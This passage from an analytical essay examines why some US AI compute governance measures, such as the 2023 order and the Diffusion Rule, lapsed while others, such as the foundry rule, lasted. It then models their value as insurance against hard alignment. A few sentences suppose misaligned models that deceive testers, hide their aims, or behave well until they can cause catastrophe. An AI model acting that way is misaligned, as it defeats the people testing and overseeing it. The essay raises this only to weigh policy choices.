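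The record of earlier presidents may understate the risk of revocation in 2025. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On the first day of his second term, Trump overturned 78 of Biden's orders and presidential memoranda, according to a student paper from Bowdoin College. *Between Two Fires* also finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing or united Congress and high public disapproval. In January 2025 Trump's party held both chambers, though Thrower noted in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that its majorities were thin.

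The political scientist Sharece Thrower, who did much of the earlier work on this subject, studied executive orders from 1937 to 2013 in *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) and found that political disagreement between presidents shortened an order's life. Lowande and Poznansky checked the data and found 65 orders whose revocation was attributed to the wrong president. They also found that about 23% of all the revocations came from a single Reagan order of 1986, which revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders. Correcting the errors left the main results much the same. But their paper's supplement shows that adding or dropping control variables could reverse most of those results, though the finding about disagreement between presidents held up best.

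Thrower has also found that orders issued during conflict between the branches of government last longer. *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to their higher quality and broader agreement. Biden signed the 2023 order under divided government, so by this finding it should have lasted longer than most.

No similar base rate seems to exist for agency rules such as the Diffusion Rule, although Thrower considers regulations more durable than orders. The nearest figure is for federal programmes. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies how reforms fare after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. He cited a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which followed the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. During their first ten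 years, programmes had a 4–5% chance each year of ending or changing form. The risk grew as the balance of parties in Congress shifted from what it was when the programme began.

An annual risk of 4–5% compounds to 15–19% over a four-year term, which is close to the figures for executive orders. At the higher rate, fewer than 2% of programmes would end or change within 118 days, as the Diffusion Rule did. But this comparison probably exaggerates how unusual the rule's early end was, because programmes have budgets, staff and recipients from the start, and the rule had little of any of these.

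### Two rules published a day apart

BIS published the Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule a day apart in January 2025, in the same legal form and under the same statute, but it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and not the foundry rule. Of the cases here, this pair comes closest to a controlled comparison. It shows that a rule's legal form, late publication and origin under Biden were not enough to make Trump's officials drop it.

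The two rules differed in whom they burdened. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had placed the reporting duty on chip factories because only a few can make these chips. It also approved 33 chip designers and 24 packaging companies in advance. The designers included Nvidia and Microsoft, which lobbied against the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule therefore required little of them, while a new competitor would have to apply for approval or rely on its factory's reports.

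The rules also had different origins. The foundry rule was partly a response to requests from industry, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described BIS as "unfazed" by warnings from American technology companies when it issued the Diffusion Rule.

Factories were also already following the foundry rule when BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule. They had completed their first reporting quarter and owed BIS a report by May 31. ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* had pointed out early in 2025 that the two rules had different start dates. Compliance may have made the foundry rule harder to drop later, but it can't explain why Trump's officials let compliance begin. The compliance date, January 31, came eleven days into his term, so they could have postponed the rule before anyone had to comply.

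The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since maintained the foundry rule, correcting its licence requirement and then, in November 2026, tightening the rule. Between those changes, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for temporarily authorised designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. The October 2026 cut-off set by the original deadline therefore never applied. A designer that applies on the last day could keep its temporary status until late June 2027. BIS said the extension would give companies time to apply and its staff time to process the applications, and it expected to approve about 20 more designers. Staff evidently still administer the rule, though they have also made it easier to comply with.

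The foundry rule was narrower, cheaper for powerful companies, aimed at China and partly requested by industry, and it took effect earlier. All of these differences favoured it, so comparing just one pair of rules can't show which of them mattered.

The foundry rule also depended on the Diffusion Rule, because it amended two of that rule's licence exceptions and relied on its worldwide licence requirement. Not enforcing the Diffusion Rule may therefore have removed much of the foundry rule's effect outside the countries covered by older controls. If so, officials kept a rule they had just made less demanding, and its survival is weaker evidence of durability than it appears.

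### Testing the explanations on all eight measures

The table below lists five features that might cause a measure to fall. A feature matches a measure's outcome if the measure had the feature and fell, or lacked it and lasted. The 2023 order, the Diffusion Rule and the affiliates rule count as having fallen, and the other five measures count as having lasted.

| Feature | Measures it gets right | Measures it gets wrong |
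|---|---|---|
| Weak legal form (an order or a voluntary agreement) | 2023 order, foundry rule, China controls, SB 53 | Diffusion Rule, affiliates rule, Order 13984, testing agreements |
| Issued in a president's last month | Diffusion Rule, China controls, testing agreements, SB 53 | 2023 order, affiliates rule, foundry rule, Order 13984 |
| Main duties had not begun | 2023 order, Diffusion Rule, foundry rule, China controls, testing agreements, SB 53 | Affiliates rule, Order 13984 |
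| Presented as AI safety rather than foreign rivalry | 2023 order, foundry rule, China controls, Order 13984 | Diffusion Rule, affiliates rule, testing agreements, SB 53 |
| Inherited from a president of the other party | 2023 order, Diffusion Rule, SB 53 | Affiliates rule, foundry rule, China controls, Order 13984, testing agreements |

Legal form predicts which measures last no better than a coin toss because it matters only when somebody in power wants to end a measure. No president seems to have wanted to end Order 13984 or the testing agreements, so their weak legal form didn't matter. It did matter for California's law, because Trump has attacked state AI laws by executive order but can't repeal them. He could revoke the 2023 order, and he did so on the day he took office.

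Late publication hurt the Diffusion Rule mainly because BIS also gave companies four months to comply, compared with 15 days for the foundry rule. A worldwide licensing system would have been hard to start in two weeks, so BIS could have avoided the problem only by publishing earlier. Biden issued the 2023 order with more than a year left in his term, but BIS spent most of that time preparing a proposal.

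Whether companies had begun to comply is the factor that best matches which measures lasted, but cause and effect may run the other way. A measure that lasts gives companies time to start complying, so most long-lived measures will have some compliance, whatever the reason they lasted. Compliance also does not guarantee that a measure will last. BIS suspended the affiliates rule after exporters had been following it for six weeks.

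Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) suggests why compliance alone might not make a measure last. He argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the interests that would bring back the old policy and leads others to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation did both. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and the airlines rebuilt their networks around free competition. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but did not break up the groups that wanted them, and Congress gradually opened new loopholes.

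On this view, spending on compliance protects a measure only if the spending loses its value when the measure ends. The foundry rule may have gained some protection this way, because a designer that has gone through the approval process has an advantage over one that hasn't. Nvidia's investment in the H20 had the opposite effect, because it gave the company a strong reason to get the restriction on that chip relaxed. No company had made an investment in compute reporting that gave it a reason to want the reports to continue.

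Durability also depends on whether a policy's results can be undone, according to Lowande and Poznansky. They found that presidents eventually revoked 21% of orders that released, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. For example, Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but the finished sections are still standing. A reporting requirement leaves nothing comparable behind, but exported chips stay where the seller delivered them, so a president who relaxes chip controls makes a more lasting change than one who tightens them.

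Presenting a measure as a response to foreign rivalry did not reliably protect it either. BIS justified the compute reports as defence planning, and the Diffusion Rule was openly meant to preserve America's lead, yet neither lasted. Whom a measure restricted seems to have mattered more. When BIS dropped the worldwide rule, the research company Kharon noted that the agency appeared to be "taking narrower aim at China's access". The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nextgov reports that BIS's reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule included harm to diplomatic relations, which fits a preference for controls that spare friendly countries.

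But targeting China can also make a measure less durable. The affiliates rule restricted many Chinese companies, so Washington could offer it as a concession in trade talks. Washington could not have used a reporting duty on American developers this way.

The 2023 order's link with Biden is probably the best explanation for its repeal. Trump had promised to repeal it, and did so three days before he told his advisers to review what agencies had done under it. But the link with Biden is the weakest of the five as a general explanation, because Trump's administration kept several of Biden's measures and suspended one of its own. Lowande and Poznansky likewise found that presidents from the same party account for most revocations, and that 29% of revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them.

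The table leaves out poor design because every measure had flaws, so poor design can't explain why some fell and others lasted. BIS called the Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule was complicated, which gave many companies and governments something to object to. But the foundry rule is complicated too, with its presumption, two lists of approved companies and temporary category of designers. The draft that BIS circulated in 2026 would have required licences even for exports to allies. Nobody seems to have cited the 2023 order's ambiguous thresholds as a reason to revoke it.

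How officials prepared the rules may have mattered more than how complicated the rules were. Thrower reports early evidence from another political scientist, Andrew Rudalevige, that orders last longer when agencies spend more time discussing them. Officials wrote the foundry rule in response to public requests, while Nvidia complained that they had drafted the Diffusion Rule in secret. If Rudalevige's finding also applies to rules, the foundry rule was more likely to last, but two rules are too few to test this.

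A sixth explanation fits the cases better than these five. A measure seems to be in danger when it burdens somebody with influence over whoever can end it. Chip companies and friendly governments had that influence in the case of the Diffusion Rule, and Beijing had it in the case of the affiliates rule through its control of rare earths. The foundry rule's burden fell mainly on a few factories and on front companies that could hardly complain in public. Order 13984 has burdened nobody so far, and companies join the testing agreements by choice. The China controls burden both Nvidia and Beijing. The administration has kept them but relaxed them several times, which is roughly what competing pressures from Nvidia, Beijing and Congress would produce.

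This explanation has weaknesses. The 2023 order cost developers little, so their influence doesn't easily account for its revocation. Trump's promise to repeal it explains more. Influence is also easy to find after the event, because somebody powerful objects to almost every regulation. Predicting what happens next would be a fairer test. If the explanation is right, the affiliates rule should stay suspended for as long as the trade truce holds, and the November 2026 control on rented chips should loosen if Nvidia regains its standing in Washington.

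### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few to choose between this many explanations. A coin toss would get at least six of the eight right about 14% of the time. If five independent explanations were each no better than a coin toss, there would be a 54% chance that at least one scored that well. The score for compliance could therefore easily be luck.

The selection of cases makes this worse, since the 2023 order and the Diffusion Rule were included because they fell, and most of the others were included for comparison because they lasted. The proportion that fell, three in eight, is therefore not evidence of how often compute rules fail. Lowande and Poznansky's figures are a better guide because they cover every type of order, whether or not it lasted, but few of those orders dealt with a technology changing as fast as AI.

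Nearly all the evidence also comes from a single change of president. On his first day in 2025, Trump revoked far more of his predecessor's orders than Bush, Obama or Trump himself in 2017 had in a full first year. A different successor to Biden might therefore have kept the compute reports. Order 13984 was the only measure to pass from Trump to Biden, and it imposed no requirements at the time.

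Some outcomes could still change. The suspension of the affiliates rule ends on January 10, 2027, and California's SB 53 is less than a year old. If BIS restored the affiliates rule and Congress overrode SB 53, the classification of two of the eight measures would reverse, and most of the scores would change.

A better study would take every rule that BIS published in the last year of several presidencies and record which ones the next administration still enforced a year later. Researchers could then compare the rules by cost, target and compliance date without knowing in advance which had failed. Nobody seems to have done this for export controls.

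## Whether the insurance argument survives the reversals

The insurance argument assumes that compute governance will be in force when governments need it. The two reversals show that it might not be, but the argument doesn't require certainty. A measure that imposes as little burden as compute reporting can be worth having even if it will probably lapse. The Diffusion Rule is far more burdensome, so to be worth having it needs a much better chance of lasting, or a government that can rebuild it quickly.

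### A simple model

A measure can avert a loss if it is still in force at the time, or if it has lapsed and a government replaces it soon enough. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard and L the loss that a working measure would then avert. Let q be the chance that the measure is in force when needed, and r the chance that a government replaces a lapsed one in time. Then:

expected benefit = p × L × [q + (1 − q) × r]

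The values p = 0.2, L = 100 and r = 0.4 are used here as illustrations, not estimates. For a fragile measure with q = 0.25, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 × 0.55 = 11. For a durable measure with q = 0.9, the bracket is 0.94 and the expected benefit is 18.8. Both measures would be worth adopting at a cost of 5 each, but only the durable one would be at a cost of 15, where the break-even q is about 0.58.

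The value of q covers only measures that work, so it could be as low as 0.25 even though, judging by the record of earlier presidents, an order like Biden's had about an 80% chance of surviving the next term. The quarterly compute reports still had not begun the day before Trump revoked the order, and officials facing a crisis that day would have had only year-old survey answers.

The formula also overstates the value of acting early, because it includes the benefit of whatever replaces a measure, and so gives 8 even at q = 0. A government that had built nothing might also respond to a crisis in time. If r₀ is the chance that it would, the gain from building early is p × L × [q + (1 − q) × r − r₀]. With r₀ at 0.3, the fragile measure adds 5 and the durable one 12.8.

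Compute reporting passes this stricter test easily. BIS expected its proposed rule to take companies 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $1 million at $200 an hour. Suppose misaligned AI would cause a loss of $100 billion, and reports could avert only a thousandth of it because somebody still has to act on them. On the fragile assumptions, the expected gain would be $5 million, enough to pay for five years of reports. (This leaves out the government's own costs and the risk that hackers steal the reports.)

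The Diffusion Rule would have cost far more, though nobody seems to have published a total. Nvidia warned that restricting sales of a single chip to China could cost it $5.5 billion, and the rule covered the whole world. With costs that high, whether the insurance argument survives depends heavily on q.

### Why the probabilities are linked

The formula works only if q and r are the chances of survival and replacement in the cases where alignment is hard. Averages over all cases can mislead, because governments' responses depend on how the problem shows up.

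If alignment is hard, models might deceive their testers or break into websites long before they can do great damage, which would give governments reason to keep or restore their rules. Or models might behave well until they can cause a catastrophe, in which case governments would see little reason to act. Suppose each possibility accounts for half of the 20% chance that alignment is hard.

| | Visible problem | Hidden problem |
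|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In force when needed (q) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replaced in time if lapsed (r) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Loss averted (L) | 50 | 150 |
| Expected benefit | 4.25 | 1.5 |

The averages of q, r and L are the same as for the fragile measure above, but the total benefit is 5.75 instead of 11. If the two losses were swapped, so that the visible problem did more harm, the total would be 13.25. Treating the probabilities as independent can therefore overstate or understate the benefit, depending mainly on whether governments get a warning before the worst harm.

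Survival and replacement are also linked, because the people who end a measure often decide whether to replace it. By December 5, 2026, 684 days after Trump revoked the 2023 order, his administration had not resumed compulsory reporting on training runs and clusters. Fast progress in AI also leaves less time both to write a new rule and to solve alignment.

### How long replacement takes

| From | To | Days | What the government or public gained |
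|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | First compulsory survey | 88 | One round of answers |
| Revocation of the 2023 order | California's SB 53 takes effect | 346 | Risk summaries and incident reports, through a state |
| Revocation of the 2023 order | Trump's June 2026 order | 498 | Early access to some models, if companies offer it |
| Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | BIS guidance on Chinese-owned buyers abroad | 383 | Clear notice that an older control still applied |
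| Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | November 2026 chip rule | 555 | Licences for about 50 countries and for some rented computing |

The 88 days are a best case, because the president who instructed BIS wanted the information. The 555 days are closer to what happens when a government wants to end a measure more than it wants to replace it. Little of that time was needed for drafting, since officials had written two earlier replacements and published neither. Replacement can be very fast when officials see a gap and agree on how to close it. BIS published its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers two days after the date of the paper that exposed the problem.

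Even the 555-day figure applies to only part of the Diffusion Rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance controlling technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage for deals with other countries. The administration hardly gave up that leverage, since it pursued deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates almost at once. But it has not replaced the restrictions on closed model weights, which were the first export controls of their kind, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. That gap had lasted 571 days by December 5.

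The November rule that succeeded the Diffusion Rule also distributes the burden differently. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reported that companies with data-centre projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India had lobbied against the Diffusion Rule. The new rule exempts buyers with American headquarters from its country licences, so the large American cloud companies got much of what they wanted even from the replacement.

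Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. At that rate, it grows by about 40% in 88 days and roughly eightfold in 555. A rule written for the old frontier would then need new thresholds to serve the same purpose.

Whether such a gap is tolerable depends on how soon governments will need the measure. Winter and Bullock plan for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years, and 555 days is 15% of that period. If the critical systems are two years away, the same gap takes up three quarters of the time available. If they are one year away, a one-off survey could still be done in time, but a successor to the Diffusion Rule that took as long as the original could not. So r is lowest when timelines are short, which is also when advance preparation is most urgent.

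### Lapsed rules and dormant powers

The most obvious objection to the insurance argument is that a policy gives no protection if it lapses before the loss. But unlike a lapsed fire policy, a lapsed regulation leaves BIS with a text containing definitions and thresholds, and with whatever its staff learned from the survey. The comparison with fire insurance also understates the danger. Forgetting to renew a policy doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas the pressure to win an AI race can lead a government to drop its rules and developers to take more risks at the same time.

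One reply is that governments should worry less about keeping rules in force and more about keeping the statutory powers and trained staff to issue new ones. The cases give this some support. The US government needed no new statute to restrict Nvidia's H20 by letter, or to impose export controls on Anthropic's newest model in June 2026, three days after its launch.

However, dormant powers can also lapse. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses of the Defense Production Act in the past 40 years, one in the autumn of 2025 and another from October 1990 to August 1991, which includes all the fighting in the Gulf War. If Congress could leave a defence production law expired through a war, it could do the same during an AI emergency.

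Congress can also narrow a power while nobody is using it for AI. The act lets the president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, and a government might use this to get computing time for urgent safety tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, the pending House bill to renew the act would limit that power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could still declare an emergency, but would have to do so before knowing what the tests would show.

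The act has probably survived because so many people find it useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have invoked it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula. A power with so many uses has supporters who don't care about AI. Their support protects the power to send a survey but doesn't ensure that an administration will use it.

Staff are harder to keep in reserve. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* proposes giving Congress its own technical experts by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it from the 1970s until 1995. But Congress closed that office by cutting off its funding, without repealing the statute that created it. Experts are also of little use if the officials in charge turn to other people, as they did for the November rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued but others wrote.

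### Waiting for a crisis

Perhaps none of this matters much, because governments will act once the danger is obvious. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* uses the events of 2026 to argue that sufficiently capable models force governments to treat them as a matter of national security, whatever their leaders think of regulation. In February 2025 Trump's vice president ridiculed "hand-wringing about safety", but in June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed an order on testing frontier models.

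Two months is much faster than 555 days, and it happened under an unusually unsympathetic administration. But the order is voluntary and limited to hacking, and Transformer concedes that it doesn't settle what should happen if a model proves unacceptably dangerous. Trump could also change his mind again.

He had already dropped one draft in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop that draft, even though it disclaimed any compulsory power.

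A crisis also tends to restore protection only against the kind of harm that caused it. Mythos led to a review of hacking abilities. The November chip rule, which Dille links to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, deals with Chinese companies' access to chips. Neither episode brought back reports on planned training or large clusters. Those reports would matter more if the problem were a model's alignment.

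Asterisk also argues that a crisis could move Congress, citing two large spending laws passed during the pandemic. It calls both bipartisan, but no Republican voted for one of them, the American Rescue Plan. These laws show that Congress can spend quickly in an emergency, which is easier than agreeing on how to regulate a new technology.

Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, gives the main reason not to rely on a crisis. Support for nuclear power in the United States fell sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island, but AI may offer no comparable warning. It "could go well up until it goes really badly", and the first serious accident might itself be the catastrophe. This problem is not visible in the table above. Mythos shows that warnings can come, but hacking ability is unusually easy to demonstrate, and a model that concealed its aims might give no such warning.

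### False confidence and backlash

A fragile rule can do harm if people overestimate its strength. Suppose a contingency plan costs 3 and would raise r from 0.4 to 0.7. Officials who think q is 0.9 would value the plan at only 0.6 and reject it. If q is really 0.25, the plan is worth 4.5, and they should have adopted it.

Something like this happened with the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which BIS considered in force but some exporters did not. Reports can also create false confidence while a rule is fully in force. Ansari argues that the 2023 order showed that compute reporting is administratively workable, but adds that nobody has tested whether companies' figures would be accurate and complete if they had reason to cheat. The claim about workability is itself overstated, because the order produced only one survey and the duties on cloud companies to report foreign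 customers never took effect.

False confidence is a reason to state plainly what a measure does and whether anyone is applying it, but it is a weak reason to have no measure. Officials without compute reports know less about training runs and could be just as complacent.

The more damaging charge is that early rules make later ones harder to pass. Leicht wrote after the AI summit in Paris in early 2025 that the safety movement should avoid "poisoned wins", meaning victories that bring in some protection but do serious political damage. He thought AI safety had become linked to Democrats closely enough to attract retaliation, but not enough for them to make it a priority. He had concluded earlier, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), that the opening created by ChatGPT was too small for people's ambitions.

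Suppose a government that had built nothing would have a 0.4 chance of acting in time, and that an early measure provokes enough hostility to halve the chance of replacing it, to 0.2. With q at 0.25, the bracket in the model becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the early measure would add nothing compared with not having acted.

It is hard to judge whether the 2023 order had such an effect. Its association with Biden clearly mattered, but the Trump administration kept and expanded the testing agreements. Transformer also reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risks, now wants Congress to "address catastrophic risk". The backlash seems to have delayed federal oversight rather than prevented it, though a 16-month delay could still be decisive if AI progresses quickly.

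Leicht's advice about the states has held up less well. He advised against another fight in California's legislature, however tempting a win there might be, and doubted that laws outside the main centres of power could change much. California then passed SB 53, and the states now impose the strongest reporting duties in the country. But Trump's attempts to override state laws are the kind of reaction Leicht predicted.

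There is also a case against durability itself. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) studies the automated systems that governments use to check compliance, and warns that whoever wins the next election inherits them. It recommends judging such reforms by what future leaders could do with them. In compute governance, a permanent power to switch off chips, created to protect the public, could let a later president punish a disfavoured company. Asterisk, which argues for more durable rules, cites the Defense Department's retaliation against Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Reporting requirements carry less of this danger than powers to refuse or disable computing, which is another reason to make reporting the most durable part of the system.

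### What would have made the two measures last

Statutes are the usual remedy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which compares ways of giving people recourse against AI systems, finds statutory rights durable but slow to arrive, and administrative ones fast but revocable. A statute requiring compute reports would have stopped Trump from ending them on his first day, but Congress would have had to pass it first. If such a bill had a 30% chance of passing and a 90% chance of lasting once passed, the chance of having it when needed would be 27%, hardly better than the fragile measure's 25%. The Federation of American Scientists sensibly suggests using both kinds of law, with quick, informal rules as a testing ground for permanent ones.

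A statute would probably have done less for the Diffusion Rule, because Congress would be very unlikely to vote for a cap on Poland's computing power. It has shown more interest in narrower measures aimed at China. By July 2026, a House committee had advanced versions of three chip bills with considerable bipartisan support, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

Neither statute would have made BIS read the reports or pursue violations. To address this, Asterisk suggests giving people outside the executive branch a way to act, as the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. The bill covers employees who disclose dangers as well as violations of law, and it would let them take a retaliation complaint to federal court if the Labor Department failed to decide it within 180 days. In 2025 it would have protected someone who revealed a dangerous training run, whether or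 not the administration cared, but it would not have given anyone a list of clusters. Asterisk acknowledges that dispersing authority can also slow down a later government with good policies.

If three governments each had an independent 50% chance of keeping a reporting duty in force, the chance that at least one would keep it is 87.5%. In practice their chances are linked, because the same companies lobby all of them and governments watch one another. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked Biden's order, and the EU has since postponed some of its duties. Still, having the duty in several jurisdictions did preserve part of the compute reports, through California and the European Commission. It could not have preserved the Diffusion Rule, because other countries had no reason to impose an American cap on themselves.

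Features built into chips stay in place when a rule ends. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each of which would cut the chip off once it had used up a licensed allowance of computation. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But even if work on such features had begun the day Biden signed his order, they would not be developed and widely deployed until between 2029 and 2031.

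Simpler features could come sooner. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but owners can reach these through the chip's own software, so a determined cheat could probably alter them. The Chip Security Act would require exporters' advanced chips to have location verification, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. An amendment by Huizenga (2026) is more cautious and would begin with an official assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them. Location checks might have shown how many chips reached Chinese-owned data centres during the non-enforcement period, which can still only be guessed. They would not have prevented the Diffusion Rule's repeal or revealed what US developers planned to train.

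Companies could have adopted the Diffusion Rule's security conditions as a common standard, and customers could have written them into contracts. Those conditions would then have survived the repeal wherever customers insisted on them. The caps and licences would still have lapsed, because a seller has little reason to refuse a paying customer.

A record-keeping standard might have been the most useful kind for compute reports. Ansari notes that cloud companies already log the chips, hours and power each customer uses, and that software working from such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. If companies had agreed to keep these logs for several years, a new administration could have used a single survey to recover much of what it had missed. Developers that train in their own data centres would have had to keep similar records themselves, because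 the cloud companies' logs would not cover them.
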